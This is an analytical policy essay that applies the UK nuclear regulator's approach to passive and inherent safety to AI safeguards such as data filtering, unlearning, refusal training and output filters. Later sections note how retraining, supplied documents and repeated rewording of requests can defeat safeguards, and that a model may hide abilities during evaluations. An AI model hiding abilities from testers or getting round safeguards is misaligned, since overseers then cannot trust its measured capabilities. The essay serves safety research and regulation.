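Operators disable some passive systems when they shut a reactor down, because falling pressure might otherwise set them off. The passive protection then depends on people disabling the right equipment at the right time. Under the AP1000's proposed rules, only two of the four final pressure-release paths and one of the two gravity supply lines might be available at certain stages.

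ONR found the safety case for shutdowns weak. Westinghouse had argued that accidents at full power were usually worse, so it had analysed few shutdown faults separately. It could not supply the full calculations behind some of the results, and the inspector suspected they were at least ten years old. In one case, a broken pipe outside the containment could drain cooling water without triggering an automatic signal to isolate the pipe. Westinghouse had to show that an operator acting after 30 minutes would be in time, or consider adding a signal.

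The AP1000's spent fuel pool resembles the pond used as an example in earlier sections. Westinghouse claimed that if all the pumps stopped, the water already in the pool, plus more from protected tanks, would keep the fuel covered for at least 72 hours.

ONR considered this approach similar to the one at Sizewell B, but Westinghouse still had to make boiling rarer. Westinghouse proposed an emergency connection to the fire-fighting water supply, which could cool the pool's heat exchangers if their usual supply failed. With this change, it estimated the pool would start to boil about once in 2,300 years.

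The steam was also a concern, because in the original design panels in the fuel building would open and release it straight into the air. Westinghouse calculated that a member of the public would receive a dose of less than 1 millisievert, but the calculation left out radioactive deposits that boiling might shake loose from the fuel. Westinghouse proposed a passive filter behind the panels. ONR received both changes too late to assess them in 2011, so the fuel pool and the shutdown analysis became two of the 51 issues that Westinghouse resolved by 2017.

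### What the 2017 acceptance meant

ONR awarded the AP1000 a Design Acceptance Confirmation in March 2017, which meant that it considered the generic design suitable for construction in Britain. An operator would still need a site licence and ONR's consent to start building. The acceptance lasts ten years unless the regulators extend it, according to the government announcement *Regulators give design acceptance to the AP1000 power station design*.

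ONR left 708 assessment findings across the whole design for a future licensee to address. Many concern evidence that only a real site, supplier or finished component can provide, so the total is not a count of dangerous faults. ONR also recorded 27 minor shortfalls that required no specific action.

Readers of ONR's summary alone could underestimate how much the assessment changed. ONR says there that Westinghouse put forward no new, significant design enhancements in the final phase. But the inspector who assessed the returning water described several "significant" changes to the containment and welcomed them as a significant contribution to safety. The difference may come from how ONR counted changes that Westinghouse had already made to its standard design for other countries, but the summary does not make this clear.

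### Small reactors at earlier stages

Several newer designs rely on passive cooling too. ONR gives their status in its ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026), which covers the year to the end of March 2026. The Rolls-Royce SMR was in Step 3 of GDA, while the BWRX-300 from GE Vernova Hitachi and the SMR-300 from Holtec had completed Step 2. (SMR stands for small modular reactor.)

The current process has three steps, and full design acceptance is possible only after the third. Completing Step 2 therefore does not give the BWRX-300 or SMR-300 the acceptance that the AP1000 received in 2017. The Rolls-Royce design was further along, in Step 3, but had not yet been accepted either.

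An early assessment may not cover every type of accident, as with the BWRX-300. This reactor uses natural circulation in normal operation and isolation condensers after a fault. Isolation condensers are the kind of system that stopped working at Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1. GE Vernova's *Deterministic Safety Analysis* for the UK assessment mainly covers the most demanding reactor faults at power, along with one accident while moving fuel. At that stage, it did not cover faults in the fuel pool or accidents that damage the core.

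Inspectors have seen such gaps before. *Lessons Learnt from the UK Generic Design Assessment Process*, by four ONR staff (Jones, Moscrop and colleagues), lists faults that international designers often leave out of their analysis, including those during shutdown, in the fuel pool and in control software. All three kinds of fault led to work on the AP1000. A designer can reasonably start with the most demanding faults, but inspectors cannot yet conclude that the BWRX-300's passive systems cover the rest.

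ONR now works closely with the American and Canadian regulators to avoid repeating each other's reviews of small reactors. The AP1000 assessment supports this approach reasonably well. The ONR inspector relied on American calculations for much of the returning-water issue and used the time saved on questions specific to the British safety case. Independent questions were still useful, since Amec Foster Wheeler's doubts led to the second set of tests being included in the safety case. Those tests changed no assumptions, so they increased confidence but did not improve the plant.

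### Sellafield: taking a risk to reach passive safety

At Sellafield, in Cumbria, old ponds and silos have been a hazard for decades because they hold radioactive waste in forms that need continual attention. The Magnox Swarf Storage Silo, for example, contains scraps of the magnesium alloy that once enclosed reactor fuel. The scraps lie under water, and magnesium reacts slowly with water to produce hydrogen, which can explode if it builds up.

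Under the 2014 SAPs, operators should put radioactive waste into a passively safe state as soon as is reasonably practicable. The aim is to turn the waste into a stable solid in a modern store, where it would stay safe with little help from machines or people. But workers must first open an old building, lift out material whose condition they may not know well and move it, using cranes, ventilation and careful procedures. While they do this, the site relies more on active and administrative measures than it would if the waste stayed where it was.

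Suppose waste in an old silo has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident each year. Retrieving the waste doubles this chance during the work, and the new store then reduces it to 1 in a million.

| Choice | Expected serious accidents over 50 years |
|---|---|
| Leave the waste in the silo | 0.0050 |
| Retrieve it in 10 years | 0.0020 |
| Retrieve it in 25 years | 0.0050 |

Retrieval in ten years cuts the total risk by more than half, even though each of those years is more dangerous than a year of doing nothing. If the work takes 25 years, the benefit disappears. The example overstates the risk of slow retrieval, because the risk should fall as the silo empties, and understates the risk of leaving the waste, because old buildings decay. If the silo's risk grew by 5% a year, the total risk of leaving the waste for 50 years would be about four times the figure in the table.

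The case for accepting a temporary increase in risk depends heavily on finishing the work, so equipment that keeps breaking down is a safety problem even if no breakdown hurts anyone. This fits how ONR regulates Sellafield. It keeps three of the site's old ponds and silos, including the Magnox silo, at its highest level of regulatory attention. In 2025/26, ONR reported progress in retrieving the waste but also problems with the reliability and availability of critical equipment. It says it took a flexible approach to help Sellafield overcome these problems.

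ONR describes the same balance for plutonium, where it wanted Sellafield to keep up the pace of conversion while controlling the risks of the work. The site has now processed its first can of plutonium residue into a stable form. Sellafield also turned more liquid high-level waste into glass than in any of the previous few years. This liquid needs cooling, so each batch turned into glass reduces the site's reliance on active cooling.

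ONR still limits the risk it will accept for the sake of speed. The retrieval work depends on Sellafield's laboratories, which analyse samples from across the site. ONR raised the laboratories to its highest level of attention in 2024/25 and is still watching them closely, although it reports good progress.

### Why some claims needed less help than others

Inspectors mostly accepted the physics of a passive system when the designer had tested it under realistic conditions. For the AP1000, they accepted natural circulation through the cooling tubes well before they accepted that enough water would run down a wall. The claims they accepted were also limited, for example to 72 hours or to a particular set of faults.

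Whether a system needed a backup usually depended on how often it would be needed and how bad a shared failure would be. Jones and colleagues found this across designs. The British demand for diversity led designers to upgrade backup systems and add extra signals to start them. A passive system may need no diverse backup if it protects against a rare fault, but it almost certainly needs one if the fault is expected every year.

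ONR was most willing to defer evidence when it depended on something that did not exist yet, such as an explosive charge from the final supplier. That is sensible at the design stage but makes an accepted claim hard to interpret. For example, the squib valves had passed GDA, but the licensee would still have had to show how reliable their explosive parts were.

Published assessments are not enough to show how well these judgements worked. Inspectors sample the evidence, so a passive feature that an assessment doesn't mention may be sound or may have received little attention. Designers may also drop their weakest claims before submission. Britain has no AP1000, so no British licensee has had to resolve the findings or show that the finished plant matches the safety case.

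Construction elsewhere has already exposed problems that were not visible on paper. When ONR accepted the design, American regulators were still investigating a new source of debris, revealed by tests of a nearly complete AP1000 in China. The debris could help block the screens through which water returns to the core after a leak. This matters because the AP1000 relies on gravity alone to move the water, whereas a pump might force it through a partly blocked screen.

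## Sorting AI safeguards as inherent, passive, active or administrative

*Designed inability*, the closest AI equivalent of inherent safety, is the claim that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability because of how its developer built it. For example, a developer might claim that a language model can't help anyone make a biological weapon because it never learned the relevant biology.

Language models get most of their capabilities from *pretraining*, in which the developer repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller sets of examples, then teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and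 colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to deal with an unwanted capability: prevent it from developing in pretraining, remove it afterwards, or constrain access to it.

To place these safeguards in the nuclear ranking, it helps to ask whether the capability is absent or only controlled, and what has to work when somebody tries to use it. A safeguard is inherent if the capability is absent. If the capability is present, a control on it is passive if nothing else has to act, active if a device has to detect the attempt and respond, and administrative if people have to follow a procedure.

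### Earlier attempts to borrow from safety engineering

The chemical industry has already sorted its safeguards in much the same way. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) lists inherent, passive, active and procedural strategies, and takes the list from guidance published in 1996.

Philosophers of technology tried to generalise across industries. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) described inherently safe design as excluding potential hazards instead of enclosing them. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collected 24 principles from the engineering literature and sorted them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards.

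Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied these four categories to AI. A model could fail safely, for instance, by declining to make an uncertain prediction and passing the case to a person. Inherent safety meant using models that people can interpret and leaving out information that has no causal connection with the outcome, which is quite different from designed inability. This suited the systems Varshney had in mind, such as those for medical diagnosis and loan approval, where wrong answers cause the harm. But a model that helps somebody make a weapon does harm by answering correctly, and being able to interpret the model does not remove the information it contains.

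*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied Varshney's categories to self-driving cars. It judged inherently safe AI to be far off and focused on safe failure and safety margins.

The nearest recent equivalent to the nuclear ranking is in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which starts from an international standard that puts inherently safe design first. The paper orders AI safeguards by where they act, from the training data through the model and the surrounding system to society, and treats this order as a rough guide to their effectiveness. But where a safeguard acts doesn't determine whether it removes a capability. Removing knowledge and training a model to refuse both change the model, for example, but only removing knowledge is meant to eliminate the capability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) comes closer to that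 distinction by putting eliminating hazards before reducing risk.

### Six safeguards compared

The table gives the most plausible class for each safeguard when a developer runs the model on its own computers.

| Safeguard | Is the capability absent? | What must work when somebody tries to use it? | Closest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model | Yes, outside its subject | Nothing | Inherent |
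| Filtering the training data | Partly or wholly | Nothing | Inherent if the absence is complete |
| Removing knowledge after training | Doubtful | The altered weights must keep suppressing it | Passive |
| Training the model to refuse | No | The model must recognise the request and decline | Active, though arguably passive |
| Automatic filters on inputs and outputs | No | A separate program must detect and block the material | Active |
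| Human review and usage rules | No | People must notice, judge and comply | Administrative |

Narrow models provide the clearest cases of inherent safety. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models with only 1,970 possible outputs, essentially a list of moves. Such a model can't explain how to make a poison, whatever anyone types. But a narrow model can still be dangerous within its own subject. Maiwald and colleagues studied models that work only with proteins but could help someone design a harmful virus. The hazard may be part of what the system is for, as it is with a reactor and its uranium.

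Data filtering means leaving documents about a dangerous subject out of pretraining. If the model lacks the capability as a result, nothing has to detect a dangerous request or block an answer. But it is hard to call filtering inherently safe by ONR's standard, which is physical impossibility, because a filter can miss documents and a model may work out some of what it never read.

Knowledge removal, often called *unlearning*, adjusts a finished model's weights to damage its knowledge of a subject. It belongs with data filtering if the knowledge is really gone, but if the knowledge is only suppressed, the altered weights are more like a shield around a radioactive source. Further training should restore suppressed knowledge more easily than deleted knowledge, and the evidence mostly suggests that unlearning suppresses it.

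Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is the hardest safeguard to classify, but the case for calling it active is stronger. The model has to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones every time, which is the job of a sensor and a controller in a nuclear plant, whereas a passive safeguard such as a concrete wall blocks radiation without having to distinguish one kind from another. Refusal training could still count as passive because the refusal is built into the weights and needs no other equipment.

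Automatic filters are clearly active safeguards. A separate program reads what the user types or what the model writes, and it has to be running, connected and sensitive enough to catch the problem.

Human review and usage rules are both administrative safeguards. Human review depends on reviewers who work for the developer, which can train and supervise them. A usage rule depends on the user, who may be the person the developer is worried about, so it is weaker than a typical nuclear procedure, which the operator's own staff follow.

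### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the main public experiment on filtering a language model's training data. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with the same design and 6.9 billion weights. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens of text, but for some of them the text was filtered.

The filter targeted biology that could be relevant to weapons. The researchers used another AI model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then removed any training document containing at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase, which used more specialised text. In a milder version, a second program checked the suspect documents in the final phase and kept the harmless ones, which cut the share removed to 4.96%.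 Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, which resembles an engineer's safety margin. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes a similar margin for keeping copyrighted or tampered material out of training data.

To test whether the knowledge was absent, O'Brien and colleagues used questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second version from 1,076 of the original questions, scoring each possible answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options. On this harder test, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On the multiple-choice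 test, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training.

The researchers found no overall loss of general ability in tests of reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and 53 academic subjects outside the filtered area. They caution that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss.

This is good evidence that filtering can keep a model from learning particular facts, but weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities as a whole, because the tests measured factual knowledge and not the ability to plan or carry out laboratory work. The models were also not very capable for their size, since training stopped once the unfiltered one had passed 50% on the original test.

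### Other filters, other results

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. They reported a 33% relative fall in performance on a test of harmful capabilities, with useful abilities preserved. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a summary of the work, gives the scores as 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after. If guessing would score 25%, as on a test with four options, the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. That is a useful reduction in risk, but it could hardly support a claim that the model lacks the harmful capabilities.

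A more precise filter might do better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. An unfiltered model could have matched its grasp of medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one-thirtieth for a model trained with document filtering. The token filter slightly reduced ability in biology, which overlaps with medicine, but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

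Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, their best-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training.

Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with up to 3 billion weights. One of their tests compared each model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, filtering lowered the average correlation by 0.124 in the largest model, while results for other proteins hardly changed. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, and filtering had almost no effect on some other families. A developer that quoted only the average could therefore claim that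 filtering had removed an ability the model still has for some viruses.

Filters also depend on accurate labels. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter when half of the training data had no labels. The filter let the unlabelled half through, and the model learned the unwanted subjects about as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training.

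It is also important to check what a developer has filtered. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the developer removed sexual content and unnecessary personal data to reduce safety risks, and left filtering for individual harms for later. That may be sensible, but it would not support a claim that the model lacks knowledge of weapons.

### What the remaining text still teaches

Even a perfect filter on training data can leave part of a capability behind. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which nobody was ever in check. When these models were first given positions with a check, their top-ranked legal reply matched the human's move in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. The models had learned what good moves look like from the rest of chess, but they were worse at recognising which moves were legal. In pairs of positions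 where the same two moves swapped legality, the largest of these models ranked the legal move higher both times in 78% of pairs, compared with 93–97% for fully trained models.

For this skill, Marosi and Antal found a simple formula for the effect of withholding examples:

remaining odds = (f + τ) ÷ (1 + τ)

Here f is the fraction of examples the developer leaves in, and τ is how much the rest of the training contributes compared with those examples. The result is the odds of a legal reply divided by the odds for a model that had every example and made the same progress elsewhere.

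Early in training, when τ was about 0.15, a perfect filter would cut the odds to 13% of the full model's, and a filter that missed 3% of the examples would cut them to 16%. Later, when τ had fallen to about 0.015, the figures would be 1.5% and 4.4%. The missed examples therefore matter more as training continues. The formula predicted other skills less accurately unless the researchers adjusted it to fit.

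The problem may be smaller for dangerous knowledge than for chess, because the rules for escaping check follow closely from the other rules. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise scientific facts, which appear in only a few documents. Filtering seems to work less well for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which a model can learn from almost anywhere in its training data.

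### When somebody trains the model further

Further training is the best available test of whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it. Marosi and Antal took chess models that had learned to escape check and suppressed the skill with a common unlearning method. When they resumed training without any examples of the skill, it largely returned within 12 steps, while models that had never been taught it barely changed. O'Brien and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. Training on unrelated text quickly weakened suppression, but models whose original training data had been filtered to exclude the knowledge still lacked it. The suppressed models' recovery is hard to explain if unlearning had removed the knowledge.

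Models trained on filtered data are harder to retrain, but further training can still teach them what was removed. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. But Marosi and Antal point out that 300 million tokens is only about 0.055% of the amount used in the original training. In their own work, they removed 97% of the text about the programming language Rust from the training data of a model with 7 billion weights. When they restored the missing text, the model closed half of its knowledge gap with 2.1% of the tokens that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level.

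Computing power is therefore unlikely to be much of an obstacle. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that restoring the lost performance of their largest protein model cost $80 or less, and that one of the training runs in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $50. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton University's CITP, also argues that data filtering alone is not enough for biological models. O'Brien and colleagues say suitable data may be the real obstacle, since the public dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make.

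Studies disagree about how model size affects the recovery of missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover it, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share. This may be because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

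A low test score is also a poor guide to how easily a capability will return. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that scored close to the minimum on a withheld skill. The scores correctly predicted which model would need less training to acquire the skill only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A measure based on each model's general progress was right 85% of the time.

Designed inability thus applies to a particular set of weights. Further training can end it, much as a change in enrichment ended the inherent safety of the tanks at Novosibirsk. The inability can last if the developer keeps the weights private and controls all further training, but it then depends partly on security and procedures.

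### When the model can read documents or use tools

A model can use facts it never learned if somebody supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the right abstract. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous material, made models worse at using the abstracts. But none of the safeguards they tested, alone or combined, withstood testers who both trained the model further and supplied the documents.

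O'Brien and colleagues argue that this may matter little in practice, because a person who can find the document could simply read it. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less reassuring when a model can search many documents, combine what it finds and explain it to a beginner.

Connecting a filtered model to a search engine therefore changes the class of its safeguard. The model can now look up the knowledge it lacks, so something has to block dangerous search results, which is an active safeguard. The safety claim has to cover the whole system, as it would for a criticality-safe tank with a pipe leading to a wide one. Connecting a chess model that can only read and write moves would not have this effect.

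Some developers could use this weakness deliberately. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave sensitive knowledge out of its model and supply it through a database that only trusted users can access. The model itself would still lack the knowledge, but the safety of the service would depend on how well the company checked its users.

### When the developer releases the weights

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify it. They then lose most of the safeguards in the lower half of the table. Users can leave out the automatic filters, nobody reviews their conversations, and the usage rules are hard to enforce. Refusal training stays in the weights, but a little further training can often undo it.

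Data filtering still works after a model's weights are published because there is nothing to switch off. This is a stronger reason to prefer it than the usual argument for passive cooling, which is that it tends to be more reliable. A pump and a natural-circulation loop normally stay under the same operator's control, whereas publishing the weights gives control to everybody, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. But anyone can then train the model further and supply it with documents, so even a filtered model no longer meets the standard for inherent safety. "Passive" is probably the better label, since the missing knowledge is a barrier that somebody can overcome with effort.

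Roland and colleagues developed a method that falls between keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model and controlling its use. During pretraining, text about a sensitive subject such as virology mainly changes a small separate module, while ordinary text trains the rest of the model. The developer can then run the model with or without the module. In tests on a model with 800 million weights, the version without its modules performed much like a model trained on filtered data and resisted a limited amount of further training about as well.

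The class of this safeguard depends on where the module is kept. If it stays on the developer's computers, the capability is still present and a single setting can restore it. The safeguard is active if software controls who may use the module, and administrative if staff do. If the developer deletes the module before releasing the weights, the result is close to data filtering.

Roland and colleagues acknowledge that no method can cleanly separate capabilities that overlap too much. For example, the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with that needed to make biological weapons, so a developer that wants its model to help with vaccine research may have to leave some of the hazard in place and rely on controls.

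## What an AI regulator could adopt from the UK approach

ONR has already had to consider AI as equipment that a nuclear operator might install. It set out its views in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a paper it wrote with the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024), this was the first time regulators from different countries had worked together on principles for AI in the nuclear industry. The paper shows how regulators who are used to demanding proof approach a technology they cannot fully analyse, though it is neither a requirement nor formal guidance.

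### AI inside a nuclear plant

The three regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does on its own. If AI helps engineers design a safety system, a failure could be serious, but the engineers can check the output before acting on it. If AI controls a reactor's protection, there may be no time to check, so either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to make up for its failure. Even an apparently harmless use can affect safety. For example, AI that cuts back maintenance on a turbine could cause more unplanned shutdowns, which put more demands on the reactor's safety systems.

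The regulators prefer the simplest technology that will do the job. In 2024 they wrote that no method existed to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give much assurance. Confidence in safety may therefore have to come from the equipment around the AI. If conventional equipment keeps the AI's outputs within a safe range, an unexpected AI failure may do no harm.

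Suppose an AI sets the speed of the cooling pumps at a spent fuel pond, and a simple electrical device stops them from running too slowly to cool the fuel. A faulty AI might waste electricity, but it could not overheat the pond by slowing the pumps. Nobody can build an equivalent device for a chatbot, because no simple rule separates harmless paragraphs about viruses from dangerous ones. Another AI model has to tell them apart, and it may have similar weaknesses. An AI regulator would therefore often be unable to require a simple device that limits what the AI can do, which is one of the best options available to a nuclear regulator.

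People are an unreliable substitute. The paper warns that staff may come to trust an AI system that usually works and stop checking it.

Under principle SC.3 of ONR's 2026 draft, the owner of a safety case should oversee any AI-generated material in it well enough to be sure that it suits its purpose. ONR also expects the owner to tell readers where AI substantially influenced the content or analysis. An AI regulator could adopt both expectations almost unchanged. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already includes a review of one of its risk assessments by the company's own model, Claude. Disclosure lets readers give such a review less weight, but it does not make the review independent.

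### What AI safety cases and laws already ask

Researchers began adapting safety cases to advanced AI in 2024. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer could make: that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the AI is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. It also suggests that regulators consider a "risk case" against the system alongside the developer's case for it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) discusses how companies could use safety cases voluntarily and how governments could require them.

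Other papers worked out individual arguments. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, outlined a case that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, based on testing it with tasks that stand in for the steps of an attack. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined an argument of this kind and found it hard to put a number on their confidence, although trying to do so could improve the case. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), Korbak, Clymer and colleagues assumed instead that an AI agent might try to leak confidential data. Testers play the part of the hostile agent to find out whether the controls would stop it.

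Clymer and colleagues listed four arguments, starting with inability, and expected developers to move down the list as AI became more capable and inability became harder to claim. Their list resembles ONR's order of preference, but ONR asks designers to stay near the top unless they have a good reason not to.

The laws barely address this choice. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological weapons, but it lets the developer choose the safeguards. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published safety frameworks, along with reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to do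 so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, comes closest to discussing design. Its examples of safeguards include filtering training data, training a model to refuse requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and limiting access. The code calls for safeguards that withstand deliberate attacks, including further training of the model, but it presents these examples as options without ranking them.

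A developer could apparently satisfy all four by describing a good output filter, without explaining why it left the dangerous knowledge in the model. A regulator that asked for this explanation would go beyond both current law and the safety case papers. The papers do not propose adopting ONR's ranking, so the details have to be inferred from nuclear practice.

### Giving reasons for a lower rank

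Suppose a company plans a general-purpose language model that it will run on its own computers. It wants to claim that the model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon.

Under an AI version of the order, the company would first consider leaving the relevant material out of the training data. If it decided against this, it would have to explain why before relying on refusals, automatic filters or human reviewers. The computing required would be a weak reason, because filtering the training data takes far less than training the model. A better reason would be evidence that filtering the data barely reduces the dangerous ability, as Maiwald and colleagues found for some families of viruses.

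The strongest objection to filtering is that it also removes useful abilities, such as help with vaccine research. ONR's principle on inherent safety allows for this by taking account of a facility's purpose. A model that answers questions about bank accounts doesn't need detailed virology, so its developer would struggle to justify leaving it in. The developer of a research assistant could justify it more easily, but a regulator could still ask whether every user needs it. The developer might offer a filtered model to the public and a separate model to laboratories whose identity and work it has checked.

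This practice works only if the regulator hears about the choice early enough. SB 53 requires a report on a new model by the time the developer deploys it. By then, removing documents from the training data would mean retraining the model, perhaps at enormous cost. An AI regulator would need to discuss the design before pretraining begins, much as ONR assesses a reactor design before construction.

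The ranking also depends on some legal force. ONR can back it up by withholding permission, and the operator has to meet the ALARP test. AI developers need no equivalent licence. The ALARP duty covers every employer in Britain, but it is very unclear whether a court would apply it to a weapon that a stranger made with a chatbot's help. Many developers are also based abroad.

Without a licence or such a duty, a regulator could still require the company to publish its reasons. Competitors and researchers could then challenge a poor explanation. This requirement would be a weaker tool than ONR's, because the company could release the model anyway.

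### Setting the proof by the possible harm

If a regulator graded the model's safety functions as ONR grades a plant's, preventing serious help with biological weapons would be in the highest category. If data filtering were the main safeguard, it would need the most demanding evidence, even though it works without detecting or responding to requests. An output filter doing the same job would need equally strong evidence.

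The company would first have to make its claim more precise. Almost any model can help a little, for example by explaining how to sterilise glassware. A better claim might be that, for a specified list of tasks, the model gives someone with a biology degree no significant help beyond what public websites offer. The company would also state in the claim that the model has no access to outside documents and that nobody has trained it further.

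Under ONR's approach, an inspector could check the evidence for one part of this claim, such as that the filter removed nearly all the dangerous documents. Suppose 10 million biology documents remain in the training data, and experts find nothing dangerous in a random sample of 3,000. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of the remaining documents are dangerous. That could still mean up to about 10,000 documents, so the company would also need to search for the most worrying ones and test what the model learned.

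Those tests should cover skills as well as facts. The company could compare how people using the model and people with only a search engine perform on harmless tasks that require similar skills. It could also retrain a copy of the model on relevant papers to see how quickly the missing ability appears.

This practice requires an agreed scale of harm. SB 53 provides one threshold, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A regulator would need further levels to decide how much evidence to require for each model. Companies currently set many of their own levels. Anthropic's August report lists changes to its thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. The changes may be sensible, but a nuclear operator cannot revise ONR's risk levels.

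The lack of settled good practice is a more serious problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not yet make claims precise enough for anyone to verify, at least about the risk of humans losing control of AI. It recommends that outside investigators concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. The argument applies less strongly to biological misuse, because testers can at least specify the help they are looking for, but nobody has settled how much help is too much.

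Her objection is a good reason not to write detailed technical rules now, but a weaker reason to delay asking for evidence, because ONR also assesses designs that no suitable standard covers. An AI regulator could likewise accept adapted standards, tests and analysis, and publish the methods that work so that good practice gradually develops.

More evidence could also mean more paperwork. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long (ai.rud.is blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). AI developers might also start treating guidance as requirements, as Fingleton found nuclear operators often do.

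The graded approach is ONR's main answer. A developer of a chess model should need only a short explanation of why the model cannot give advice about pathogens. For a general-purpose model, the regulator could ask for a concise main argument and check a sample of the supporting evidence. ONR also says in the draft that the main user of a safety case is the dutyholder. If an AI company's engineers never consult its safety case when they change the model, it is probably too long or covers the wrong things.

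### Limiting claims about new safeguards

The reasons for ONR's limits on reliability claims apply strongly to AI, but the nuclear numbers do not transfer easily.

Suppose the company adds an automatic filter that blocks 99% of the dangerous requests in a test. A nuclear engineer might call this one failure in 100 demands. But a person who wants dangerous information can keep rewording the request. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is:

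1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than this. Once one wording works, other people can reuse it, and it may work on every copy of the model. This resembles a common cause failure, except that an attacker is looking for the cause.

A regulator could therefore require the company to state how a safeguard performs against a determined person with a specified amount of time, skill and computing power. It could also limit how much credit it gives refusals, because they depend on the same model weights as the abilities they are supposed to restrain. ONR sets such a limit for safety systems that share parts with ordinary equipment. Copying its figure of one failure in 10 demands would be arbitrary, though, because that figure isn't based on data about AI.

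Any numerical limit depends on being able to measure failure rates meaningfully. The joint nuclear paper and Barrett and colleagues both give reasons to doubt that this is possible. For now, a rule without numbers may be better, such as one against relying entirely on a single novel safeguard to argue that a catastrophe will be prevented.

Measurement is harder still if a model suspects it is being tested, because it might hide an ability, and a low score would then not show that the ability is missing. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

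For example, suppose that before testing, experts think there is a 20% chance that the company's model has the dangerous ability. If the tests would reveal the ability 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2.4%. If the model sometimes hides the ability, so that the tests would reveal it only half the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 11%.

The company can reduce its dependence on such tests by using evidence that the model cannot alter through its behaviour, such as the record of which documents the filter removed, which is the same whether or not the model recognises a test. Retraining can also help, because the model would probably regain a hidden ability faster than it would learn a new one. A safety case with both kinds of evidence would resemble the case for a reactor vessel, where inspections can reveal problems that manufacturing records miss,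 and vice versa.

### Keeping a backup

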